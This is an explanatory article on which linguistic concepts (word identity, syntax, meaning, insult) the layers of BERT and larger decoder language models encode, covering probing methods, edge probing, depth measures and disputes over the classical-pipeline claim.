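# Which linguistic concepts the layers of text classifiers encode

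## Layers, representations and linguistic concepts in a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email filters sort messages into spam and not spam, and moderation tools mark some comments as toxic. Many classifiers build on a language model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict missing or following words. The network processes text in steps called layers. Each layer produces a new set of numbers to represent the text, and the classifier uses the last set to choose the category.

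The numbers in a layer are unlabelled, so an engineer can print all of them for a given comment and still not know whether they encode that the comment contains a verb or insults someone. Researchers therefore test whether properties that a person can name, such as past tense or insult, can be recovered from the numbers at each layer, and whether the classifier's label depends on them. This matters in practice because a toxicity classifier that reacts only to swear words may agree with a better one on most comments but fail on veiled toxic comments.

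### From sentence to label

For example, a toxicity classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, might process the comment "You are a clown." *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the model's design. The figures here are for BERT-base, the smaller of the paper's two versions.

The software first cuts the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. If all four words stay whole, they and the full stop make five tokens. The software then adds a special token, written [CLS] for "classification", at the front and a separator at the end, so the model receives seven.

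Next, the model looks up each token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers. It adds a second list for the token's position and a third that marks which of two sentences the token belongs to, since BERT can also take sentences in pairs. The sum is layer 0. It does not yet depend on the surrounding words, so "clown" has the same 768 numbers in "You are a clown." and "She hired a clown.", where it is in the same position.

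Twelve transformer layers follow, each with two steps. The first, self-attention, computes for each token a set of weights over all the tokens in the sequence and mixes their information into that token in proportion to the weights. BERT-base runs twelve such mixings in parallel in every layer. In the second step, a small network processes each token's numbers separately. The result is a new list of 768 numbers per token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. From layer 1 onwards, the hidden state of "clown" can differ between the two comments because it contains information from "you are" in one and "she hired" in the other.

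A model with L layers therefore yields L + 1 sets of hidden states, counting the embeddings as layer 0. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) uses the same convention. The seven tokens of the clown comment produce 13 × 7 × 768 = 69,888 numbers.

The classifier predicts the label from only 768 of these numbers, the hidden state of the [CLS] token at layer 12, which is called the [CLS] representation. The [CLS] token doesn't stand for any word, so its hidden state can collect information about the whole comment and serve as a summary. A classification head, usually a single table of weights with one row per label, computes a score for each label by multiplying the 768 numbers by the weights in that label's row and adding up the products. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.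 If "toxic" scores 2 and "not toxic" scores 0, the probability of "toxic" is about 0.88.

### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder in which each token's representation can depend on the tokens to its left and right. RoBERTa, a successor that often appears in research on classifiers, has the same architecture but was trained on more text. *Koa-decision* (2026) describes such encoders, with a task-specific head, as the standard for text classification.

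Llama, from Meta, and the GPT models belong to the other family, the decoders. A decoder produces text from left to right, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the clown comment, the hidden state of "you" can reflect that somebody is calling "you" a clown if the model is an encoder, but not if it is a decoder, because "clown" comes later. A [CLS] token at the front would be useless in a decoder, because its hidden state could not draw on any of the comment.

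*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) describes two ways to make a classifier from a decoder. The first attaches a classification head to the last token's hidden state at the last layer, much as BERT does with [CLS], because only that position can draw on the entire text. The second keeps the decoder as a text generator. The prompt contains the comment and a list of permitted labels, each with a short identifier such as a capital letter, and the model learns to write the right one. *Koa-decision* reduces the output to a single token, which the model chooses by ordinary next-token prediction, without a separate head.

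This matters when comparing layers across the two families, because "the representation of the text at layer 8" may mean the first token's state in one experiment, the last token's state in another and the average of all token states in a third.

### What pretraining supplies and what fine-tuning adds

A classifier of this kind goes through two rounds of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from unlabelled text. BERT's main pretraining task is to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. The training program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a placeholder and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. This mix is meant to keep the model from depending on the placeholder, which never occurs in later use. BERT also learns to predict whether the second of two sentences followed the first in the source, a task that RoBERTa dropped.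 Decoders have the simpler task of predicting the next word.

Gap-filling exercises don't mention grammar, but a model that has learned grammar does better at them. To fill the gap in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table" with "are" rather than "is", a model has to connect the gap with "keys" and not with the nearer noun "cabinet". Other gaps are easier to fill with knowledge of meaning, or of what people tend to say to each other when they are angry. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, suggests that attempts to build linguistic structure into neural models by hand have gained little, probably because the models already learn it from ordinary training.

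In fine-tuning, the second round of training, developers add the head to the pretrained model and train on texts labelled for one task. All of BERT's weights change in this round, but only the head's are new. For a two-label task, the head has 1,536 weights, in a model of 110 million. Decoders are larger, and Yousefiramandi and Cooney leave the original weights unchanged, training only the head and some small matrices added inside each layer.

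The difference in the amount of data explains why pretraining teaches the model language and fine-tuning teaches it the task. BERT's pretraining text contained 3.3 billion words, which gave the model roughly half a billion gaps to fill in one pass. Devlin and colleagues tested fine-tuning on labelled datasets of 2,500 to 392,000 examples, and three passes over each were enough. A label such as "toxic" contains no information about nouns or verb endings, so a model would learn English very slowly from labels alone.

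A classifier learns where to draw the line from labelled examples, and that line depends on the people who wrote the labelling instructions. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding Abuse* that some messages count as hate speech in one research dataset and as merely offensive in others. More raw text would not settle which definition a given classifier should follow. The split between pretraining and fine-tuning is still a matter of degree, since fine-tuning can change what the model learned in pretraining. This matters particularly for the [CLS] representation. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, because pretraining shaped it only for the sentence-pair task.

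### Levels of linguistic concept

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) borrows a definition of a concept as a class of objects that share certain properties. By this definition, "words ending in *-er*" and "insulting comments" are both concepts. Linguists sort such classes by the kind of knowledge needed to identify their members.

Lexical concepts concern the form and identity of words. One example is the suffix in "bigger", which a person can spot without knowing what the word means. Syntactic concepts concern how words combine. In the clown comment, for example, "a" opens a noun phrase. Semantic concepts concern meaning, such as the fact that "clown" denotes a person. Li illustrates the difference between syntax and semantics with two sentences from the linguist Noam Chomsky. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical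 but meaningless, while the same words in reverse order, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are also ungrammatical.

Researchers categorize linguistic concepts differently. Sajjad and colleagues group parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with word structure and meaning, and use "syntactic" only for labels that describe a word's place in a phrase. Other researchers call parts of speech syntactic. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about where a model encodes "syntax" simply because they tested different labels.

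Insult belongs to a further level, which can be called social meaning. Perspective API is a service that scores comments, and its page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave the discussion. The service separately scores several narrower attributes, including insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. The documentation of garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses, defines insult as an insulting, inflammatory or negative comment towards a person or group.

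That gloss needs a target as well as a tone. "He trained as a clown" uses the word without insulting anyone. "You are a genius" is an insult when written under somebody's blunder, though none of its words are offensive. Between friends, "You are a clown" may be affectionate. *Social Bias Frames* (2019), a scheme for annotating posts, has separate labels for how offensive a post is, whether its author seems to have meant offence, which group it targets and what it implies about that group. It also has a label for whether the author may belong to the targeted group, since that changes how readers take the words. Some of this information is not in the text, so a classifier that sees only one comment can at best register cues to intent.

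Waseem and colleagues classify abuse by whether it targets a particular person or a category of people, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. They compare the difference between explicit and implicit abuse to the difference between a word's literal meaning and its associations. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives an example of implicit abuse, "Someone of your background must find this task challenging", which implies that the person is inferior.

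Researchers define explicit and implicit abuse differently. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) uses a keyword rule, under which abuse is explicit only if it contains slurs or profanity. The 2025 taxonomy gives "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" as a clear example of explicit abuse, but the keyword rule would classify it as implicit because it contains neither. The broader usage, which is more natural, treats abuse as explicit when it is expressed in openly insulting or profane words, and as implicit when the reader has to infer it from meaning or context.

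### Concepts as directions

To explain how a list of 768 numbers could hold a concept such as insult, researchers most often treat the list as a point in a 768-dimensional space and the concept as a direction in that space. Two dimensions are enough to show the idea.

Suppose a layer represents each comment with two numbers, and we have two pairs of comments, each with an insulting version and a polite one. In the first pair, the insult is at (3, 4) and the polite version is at (1, 2). In the second, the insult is at (5, 2) and the polite version is at (3, 0). Neither number alone identifies the insults, because a first number of 3 occurs in both an insult and a polite comment, and so does a second number of 2. But the step from polite to insulting is the same diagonal in both pairs, two to the right and two up. This diagonal is the direction for insult, and the sum of a comment's two numbers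 measures how far along it the comment lies. The sum is 7 for both insults and 3 for both polite comments, so any cut-off between 3 and 7 separates the insults from the polite comments.

Probes and concept activation vectors can both use directions in the space of a model's hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from hidden states, and in its simplest form it applies a cut-off along a direction. A concept activation vector is a direction that researchers compute from example texts.

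The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts lie along directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses has a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. Their counterexamples to the strong version include days of the week. Weekdays form a cycle, and a model can lay them out in a circle with Sunday next to Monday, whereas a single straight line would put those two at opposite ends. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature without a direction was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this sort is definite only if it names the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset.

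Profane insults and veiled ones may not lie in the same direction from their polite counterparts, so a direction computed from profane insults may miss veiled ones.

### Encoded, at which depth, and used

Three questions about a concept remain, and they need separate evidence.

A layer encodes a concept if a classifier can predict the concept from the layer's hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a test for this that uses two models. The original model might map a text to a sentiment label. A second, small classifier takes the original model's hidden states at some layer and tries to predict something else, such as parts of speech. Its accuracy depends on the small classifier and its training data as well as on the layer, so low accuracy is weak evidence that the layer doesn't encode the concept. For example, a linear classifier can miss a concept that is encoded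 nonlinearly.

Another is the depth at which the concept becomes readable. Each layer computes its output only from the layer before it, so layer 9, taken over all the tokens together, cannot contain any information about the comment that layer 0 lacked. The layers rearrange this information, and may bring together what was scattered over several tokens into one hidden state, in a form that a simple classifier can read. Saying that a concept "emerges at layer 6" means that it becomes easy to read there.

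The last question is whether the classifier uses the concept, so that changing the concept inside the model changes the output. The two-dimensional example shows that the answer can differ from the answer to the first question. If the head computes its toxicity score by adding the two numbers, moving a polite comment two to the right and two up raises its score from 3 to 7. If the head instead subtracts the second number from the first, the score doesn't change along the direction in which the insulting and polite versions differ. Both comments in the first pair score −1 and both in the second pair score 3, so the two versions always receive the same label. A probe would still separate the insults perfectly, because the points have not moved.

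Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* that if a model relies on an encoding, removing it should harm the model's performance on a task that needs it. Without testing this, we can't rule out that a readable concept is what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which an earlier step produced and no later step uses. A fine-tuned classifier can easily carry such information, because pretraining taught it to match verbs with their subjects, and its layers may keep doing so whether or not the toxicity label depends on the result.

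## Reading grammar and meaning from the layers of BERT

Natural language processing (NLP) long relied on a pipeline of programs. One program labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A parser used those labels to work out how the words combined, and later programs found names, determined who did what to whom, and linked each pronoun to the person or thing it stood for. In 2019 researchers proposed that BERT, which contains no such programs, goes through similar steps in a similar order from its lowest layer to its highest. The best-known statement of this idea is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), by Tenney, Das and Pavlick.

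According to *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019), Peters and others had found a similar layering in earlier language models in 2018, with word structure in the embeddings, local syntax in the lower layers and longer-range meaning in the upper ones. The 2019 work extended the finding to BERT and provided ways to measure a concept's depth. Over the next three years, other researchers repeated the experiments and disputed how to interpret the measurements.

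### Probing one layer at a time

To find out where BERT-base encodes tense, a researcher collects sentences and labels each as past or present. She freezes the model's weights, runs every sentence through the model and saves the hidden states at one layer, say layer 5. If she takes only the [CLS] token's state, each sentence becomes a list of 768 numbers with a label attached. She trains the probe on most of these examples and tests it on the rest. She repeats the procedure with a new probe for each remaining layer, which gives her thirteen accuracies, one for each layer from 0 to 12.

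The model is frozen because training on tense labels would otherwise change its layers, and the experiment would partly measure what the model learned from the labels. The probe has to be small because a large classifier might learn to identify tense from the words on its own, and its accuracy would then be little evidence of what the layer encodes. Even a very small probe can learn something on its own, and researchers later designed controls to detect this.

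A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. If 60% of the test sentences are in the past tense, a probe that always predicts "past" scores 60%. Jawahar and colleagues added a more demanding baseline by running their probes on an untrained BERT, which has the same architecture but random weights. A probe on its top layer could predict sentence length with about 91% accuracy, so a high score for sentence length doesn't show that BERT learned anything in pretraining.

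### Edge probing

Much of grammar concerns particular words or the relation between two of them, which a single label per sentence cannot capture. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney et al., 2019) introduced edge probing to address this. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two marked stretches of text (spans), and a label. In graph theory, an edge is a line between two points, and here it is the labelled link between two spans. In the sentence "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", the span "Pierre Vinken" has the label "person". The pair "Pierre Vinken" and "join" has the label ARG0, which marks the one who does the joining.

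Since every task has this form, they can all use the same probe design and the same measure, F1, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of the true labels that it finds. But the tasks also become easier, because the probe is given the spans and only has to label them. A high score in edge probing therefore does not show that BERT would make a good parser. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) notes that systems for part-of-speech tagging or entity recognition normally work through a text token by token, whereas edge probing turns these tasks into classification.

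Tenney, Das and Pavlick applied the method to eight tasks.

| Task | What the probe has to label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | the class of a word | "board": noun |
| Constituents | the type of a phrase | "the board": noun phrase |
| Dependencies | the grammatical relation between two words | "Vinken" and "join": subject |
| Entities | the kind of thing that a name stands for | "Pierre Vinken": person |
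| Semantic roles | the part that a phrase plays in an event | "Pierre Vinken" and "join": the one who joins |
| Semantic proto-roles | properties of a participant in an event | "Pierre Vinken" and "join": is aware of the event |
| Relations | how two things are connected | "storm" and "flood": cause and effect |
| Coreference | whether two expressions stand for the same thing | "Pierre Vinken" and "he": yes |

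They also changed what the probe reads. Instead of one layer's hidden state, it receives a mixture of all of them:

mixed state = γ × Σ s(ℓ) × h(ℓ)

h(ℓ) is a token's hidden state at layer ℓ, s(ℓ) is the mixing weight of that layer, Σ means the sum over all layers, and γ is a single number that scales the result. A softmax produces the mixing weights, so they are positive and sum to 1. Training adjusts the mixing weights together with the probe, separately for each task, and leaves BERT's own weights frozen. If the coreference probe ends up with most of its weight on layers 8 to 10, those layers were the most useful to it.

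### Two measures of depth

The first measure, the centre of gravity, is the average layer number, with each layer counted according to its mixing weight:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s(ℓ)

Suppose a small model has layers 0 to 3, and training gives them the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9.

The other measure, the expected layer, requires a series of probes. One probe reads only layer 0, the next a mixture of layers 0 and 1, the next a mixture of layers 0 to 2, and so on to the top. The gain Δ(ℓ) is the rise in the score when layer ℓ joins the mixture. The expected layer is the average layer number, with each layer counted according to its gain:

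expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

If the four probes for the small model score 70, 80, 88 and 90, the gains are 10 for layer 1, 8 for layer 2 and 2 for layer 3. The expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 20 = 1.6.

The two results differ because the measures treat repeated information differently. The centre of gravity comes from one probe that reads all the layers at once. If layer 3 contains the same information as layer 1 in a form that is easier to use, training can shift weight to layer 3. The expected layer counts only what layer 3 adds to the layers below it. It also leaves out everything a probe can read from layer 0, so the result of 1.6 describes only the 20 points gained above the layer 0 score of 70.

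A centre of gravity can also be hard to interpret on its own. In a model with layers 0 to 12, a probe that puts all its weight on layer 6 has a centre of 6, and so does a probe that spreads its weight evenly over all thirteen layers.

### The order in English BERT

Averaged over the test data, six of the eight tasks that Tenney and colleagues studied followed the classical order. Part of speech came lowest, followed by parsing (both constituents and dependencies), entities, semantic roles and coreference. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) point out in *A Matter of Framing* that the other two tasks, proto-roles and relations, did not follow this order.

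Tenney and colleagues then followed individual sentences through the layers and found that some did not follow the average order. One of them begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Here "Toronto" refers to a sports team, not the city, and "smoked" means "beat". The probes settled on the semantic role of "Toronto", the thing smoked, by layer 2 or 3, but the entity label changed from place to organisation only over layers 3 to 7. A pipeline would have used the entity type to find the role, but in this sentence the role came first and may have helped to correct the entity type.

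Another sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", followed the expected order more closely. The probes at first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date, although "China Today" is the name of a broadcaster here. The part of speech changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changed to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The role of the one who acts became a candidate label only from layer 6 onwards.

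The pipeline claim therefore has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that, on average over many sentences, information about grammar becomes readable in earlier layers than information about meaning. The stronger version is that BERT computes each concept in a particular layer or small group of layers, and later steps build on the result. The order of the averages supports only the weaker version, and the sentence about Toronto is a counterexample to a strict form of the stronger one.

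### Surface, syntactic and semantic tasks

Jawahar and colleagues used single-layer probes to test BERT-base on ten tasks, which other researchers had sorted into surface, syntactic and semantic groups. The table gives the percentage accuracy at the lowest layer they probed, the best layer and the top layer.

| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
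| Which words occur | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of main phrases | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Disturbed word order | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
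| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Swapped clauses | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |
| Noun or verb replaced at random | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |

From these results they concluded that BERT encodes surface information in its bottom layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. The averages fit this order, since the best layer is on average 3.5 for the surface tasks, 7.3 for the syntactic tasks and 8.6 for the semantic tasks. But the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6 to 9, which falls within the semantic tasks' range of 6 to 12. Without the task of spotting a randomly replaced word, the semantic average drops to 7.75, less than half a layer above the syntactic average.

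The grouping is also debatable. English marks tense and number largely through word endings, and many linguists would count both as grammar. If the three tasks on tense and number move to the syntactic group, its average stays at 7.3 and the semantic average rises to 10.5. The order then looks much clearer, but only two tasks remain in the semantic group.

Some of the peaks are also very flat. Probe accuracy for tense is 89.5% at layer 5, 90.0% at layer 9 and 89.5% at layer 12, so it would be a mistake to call layer 9 the location of tense. The peak can also depend on how it is measured. Subtracting the accuracy of the untrained BERT at each layer moves the best layer from 6 to 9 for the number of the subject, and from 7 to 1 for the number of the object.

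Jawahar and colleagues took all these readings from the [CLS] representation, which probably lowers the scores of the early layers. At layer 0, the [CLS] token contains nothing about the sentence, and information reaches it only through self-attention in the layers above. This would explain why accuracy at identifying which words occur in the sentence rises from 24.9% at layer 1 to 65.0% at layer 2, even though the token embeddings already identify every word at layer 0. A low score in an early layer can therefore mean that information about a concept has not yet reached [CLS], although a probe on the individual words would find it.

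They found a different pattern when they looked at phrases directly. They represented each of 3,000 phrases by the hidden states of its first and last tokens, and did the same for 500 stretches of text that were not phrases. They then used a program to sort all of these into ten clusters without any labels, and scored how well the clusters matched phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The score was 0.38 at layer 1, 0.16 at layer 8 and 0.19 at layer 12. Phrase type is syntactic information, but by this test it was clearest at layer 1, while the sequence of main phrases was easiest to read at layer 7.

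Their test of how BERT combines words gives better evidence for grammar in the middle layers. They trained a second network to approximate BERT's representation of a sentence as a sum of one term per word, with each term depending on the word and its position. Position meant the word's place in the sentence in one version and its place in the syntax tree in another. Up to layer 4, counting words from right to left gave a closer approximation than using the tree. From layer 5 upwards, the syntax tree gave the smallest error at every layer, and random trees did worse.

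### Dutch and multilingual models

All these results concerned one model and one language. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) tested BERTje, a Dutch BERT model, and multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. They probed both models on Dutch text for parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference, and found roughly the same order that Tenney and colleagues had found in English.

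The mixing weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then declined, and they always peaked earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. So the same concept in the same language can lie at different depths in two models of the same design. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the weights decline because of the pretraining task. BERT has to output words, so its last layers may convert general features back into information about particular words. A model with a large vocabulary from many languages may have to start this conversion earlier.

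Their results also show that the choice of layer can make little difference. For named entities, accuracy ranged only from 97.9% to 99.1%, so an expected layer would average over a total gain of about 1.2 percentage points. A random change of 0.3 points at layer 10 would make up a quarter of that. Adding a layer sometimes lowered accuracy, even though the probe could still read all the earlier layers. De Vries and colleagues take this as a sign that those probes had overfitted, meaning they had learned accidental features of the training data.

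They then examined part-of-speech tagging alone, using a separate probe for each of the thirteen layers in both models. For 85% of the test tokens, all 26 probes gave the right answer, so any difference between the layers came from the remaining 1,720 tokens. Scores for closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, rose over about the first six layers and then stayed level. The probes could recognise nouns from early layers, while their scores for verbs kept improving for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in the later layers, and the probes confused nouns with adjectives far more often in the second half of the network than in the first.

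A single peak layer for "part of speech" averages over all these patterns. De Vries and colleagues conclude that combining information from several layers may be more useful than choosing the layer with the best overall score. The same caution would apply to a broad label such as "toxic", which covers both slurs and veiled remarks.

### How the definition of a concept affects its depth

Kuznetsov and Gurevych asked whether the order in which BERT's layers encode linguistic concepts depends on how linguists define those concepts. They chose semantic roles because linguists define them in several competing ways. John has the same semantic role, the giver, in "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John", although he is the subject of only the first.

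PropBank labels such participants with numbers, which keeps it close to syntax. VerbNet uses about thirty general roles, such as Agent and Instrument, and groups verbs by their behaviour. FrameNet defines separate roles for each type of situation, for example Buyer and Seller for a purchase. In the English data for this experiment, the three schemes had 5, 23 and 189 different labels. All three applied to the same sentences, so differences in the results could not come from the choice of text.

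The probes took the layers of multilingual BERT as input, with separate mixing weights for the verb and the participant. For the participant, the probes for all three schemes relied mostly on the layers that a probe for grammatical dependencies also used. For the verb, the PropBank probe relied on those same layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower layers that encode word identity. This makes sense because a label such as Buyer depends on its verb. Tenney and colleagues found semantic roles in later layers than parsing, but they used PropBank, the scheme most closely tied to syntax, and another scheme might have given a different result.

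In German, the verb weights for PropBank looked like those for VerbNet and FrameNet. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to the origin of the German labels, which their makers had converted to the PropBank format from a corpus with FrameNet labels. The numbering still followed groups of verbs with similar meanings. The depth of a concept can therefore depend on how annotators produced its labels, even when two datasets use the same name for it. For the same reason, probes trained on two datasets of abusive language might place "insult" at different depths in the same model.

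Kuznetsov and Gurevych still found the general order in both languages. Probes for basic word properties used low layers, and a probe for whether one sentence follows from another used deeper ones.

### Distance between words

*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) proposes that depth also depends on the length of the context an example involves. A part-of-speech example concerns one word, while a coreference example may link a pronoun to a name many words earlier. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will appear in deeper layers than part of speech for that reason alone.

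Suppose that BERT resolves short examples at layer 3 and long ones at layer 7, whatever the task. A task with 90% short examples has an average depth of 3.4, and one with 30% short examples has an average depth of 5.8. The gap of 2.4 layers comes entirely from the lengths, even though it looks like a difference between two concepts.

Jawahar and colleagues had seen an effect of distance within a single task. They hid the verb of a sentence and trained a probe to predict from the verb's hidden state whether it should be singular or plural. They sorted the test sentences by how many attractors they contained. An attractor is a noun between the subject and the verb that is singular when the subject is plural, or plural when the subject is singular. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the only attractor is "cabinet".

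With no attractor, the subject stood 1.5 words from the verb on average, and the probe scored 90.9% at layer 1 and 95.7% at layer 8, the best layer. With one attractor, it scored 40.4% at layer 1 and 75.7% at layer 8. With four, it scored 20% at layer 1 and peaked at 48.9% at layer 9. Guessing would score about 50%, so the layer 1 probe was probably following the nearer nouns. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs its deeper layers for long-distance connections, although with four attractors even the best layer did no better than guessing. The concept was the same in all these sentences, but the probe's score rose only about 5 points after layer 1 with no attractor, compared with more than 25 points in the harder cases.

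### Disputes over the method

The order may also depend on the type of probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) compared ordinary probes with a prompt-based method on a decoder model. It computed each task's centre of gravity from the attention heads (parallel mixing units inside each layer) that the task needed. With prompts, semantic roles came first and parts of speech last, nearly the reverse of the classical order. The ordinary probes gave yet another order. The paper recommends using several probing methods.

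In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu and colleagues re-examined the work of Tenney and Jawahar and found no conclusive support for a pipeline-like separation of layers. Their own probe also accounted for token position and the random starting point of its training. They accept that BERT has linguistic structure but doubt that depth is the best way to describe it.

A method that needs no trained probe also supports the weaker claim of an average order. Li fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the hidden states of ordinary text at each layer. About 1,000 sentences were enough for this. A token whose hidden state is improbable under this distribution has a high surprisal. He then compared normal sentences with sentences that contained an error of grammar, meaning or common sense.

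In the lowest layers, surprisal mostly reflected how rare a word was. Grammatical errors raised it at earlier layers than errors of meaning did, which agrees with the average order from the probes. Errors of common sense did not raise it at any layer of RoBERTa. But the models' own word predictions were generally better than the Gaussian method at picking the normal sentence from each pair, with the largest advantage on meaning and common sense. The layers evidently contained some information about these errors that Li's measure could not detect.

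## Where larger language models hold words, syntax and meaning

Most large language models since BERT have been decoders, many with billions of weights and several times as many layers as BERT-base. Researchers have tested these models layer by layer to see whether word identity still comes lowest, grammar next and meaning highest. Word identity is still easiest to read near the input, but the rest of the order holds less well. In the decoders tested, syntax is readable at almost every depth, and the meaning of an individual word is often easiest to read far below the top layer.

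Layer 8 is two thirds of the way up BERT-base but a quarter of the way up a model with 32 layers, so comparisons between models need to measure depth as a share of total layers. All the evidence comes from models with public weights, because outside researchers cannot probe the hidden states of a closed model.

### Word identity and inflection

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's lexeme (the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (such as plural or past tense). They trained a linear probe and a small neural network for each property at every layer. The models had 12 to 48 layers and ranged from BERT-base to decoders with about 7 to 8 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

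In English, the linear probes identified the lexeme with 80% to 100% accuracy at the lowest layers. Their accuracy fell with depth, most in the encoders and least in the larger decoders. For inflection, accuracy stayed near 90% to 100% at every layer, with no clear peak in these models.

A probe can score well by memorising which label goes with which word. To measure this, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on inflection and 45% on the random labels has a selectivity of 0.5.

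Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6 across models and languages. For lexemes it was close to zero at every depth, so the probes learned arbitrary labels about as well as lexemes. A probe that can recognise the form "walked" can attach either kind of label to it. The early layers evidently make word forms easy to recognise, but these scores don't show that those layers group "walk" with "walked".

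The fall in lexeme accuracy also varied widely between the six languages in the experiment. In Turkish, accuracy fell from 95% to 25%, while in Russian and Chinese it stayed between 60% and 80% in the later layers. Rare words caused most of the errors, and Turkish has many rare forms because its words take so many endings. Some of the gap between lexeme and inflection accuracy may come from the difficulty of the tasks, since there are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from.

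Word identity also does not decline steadily through the layers of every model. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover the exact input token from its hidden state in the decoders Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and in two embedding models, which are trained to represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. Accuracy was high in the lowest layers, fell to a low point around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and then fell again near the output.

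### Syntax and meaning in whole sentences

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared how LLMs encode syntax and meaning, mainly without trained probes. They built about 2,000 pairs of short sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with an English paraphrase.

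At each layer, they found the nearest neighbour of every original sentence and checked how close together the partners of those two sentences lay. They then did the same starting from the partners. The score is 0 if the two sets of sentences have unrelated layouts and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match.

Their main model was DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion weights. When they joined the hidden states of each sentence's last six tokens end to end, the score for shared syntax was above 0.7 at every layer. The score for paraphrases started low in the early layers, peaked in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last. Two smaller decoders, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, gave broadly similar results, although in Gemma the high scores for meaning came earlier and were followed by a dip.

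In DeepSeek-V3, meaning becomes clear later than syntax, as it did on average in BERT, but syntax remains clear in the later layers. The lowest layers may score high on syntax without working out the structure of a sentence, because most words have a usual part of speech, so the token embeddings, joined in order, already contain much of the part-of-speech sequence.

Acevedo and colleagues then tried to remove one kind of information and keep the other. They averaged the hidden states of many sentences with the same parts of speech, which should preserve the shared structure and cancel out the differing meanings. They called the average a syntax centroid. For a semantic centroid, they averaged a sentence's translations into six languages. They removed a centroid *c* from a sentence's representation *x* with this formula:

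x − (x·c / c·c) × c

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. If x is (3, 1) and c is (1, 1), x·c is 4 and c·c is 2. Dividing 4 by 2 gives 2, and subtracting 2 × (1, 1) from x leaves (1, −1), which has no component in the direction of c.

Two tests measured the effect, each at its best layer. In the syntax test, a linear classifier predicted the sequence of parts of speech with 85% accuracy before any removal, 10% without the syntax centroid and 85% without the semantic centroid. In the meaning test, the right paraphrase was among the three sentences closest to the original in 85% of cases before any removal, 66% without the semantic centroid and 90% without the syntax centroid. Removing randomly chosen centroids changed either result by at most four points.

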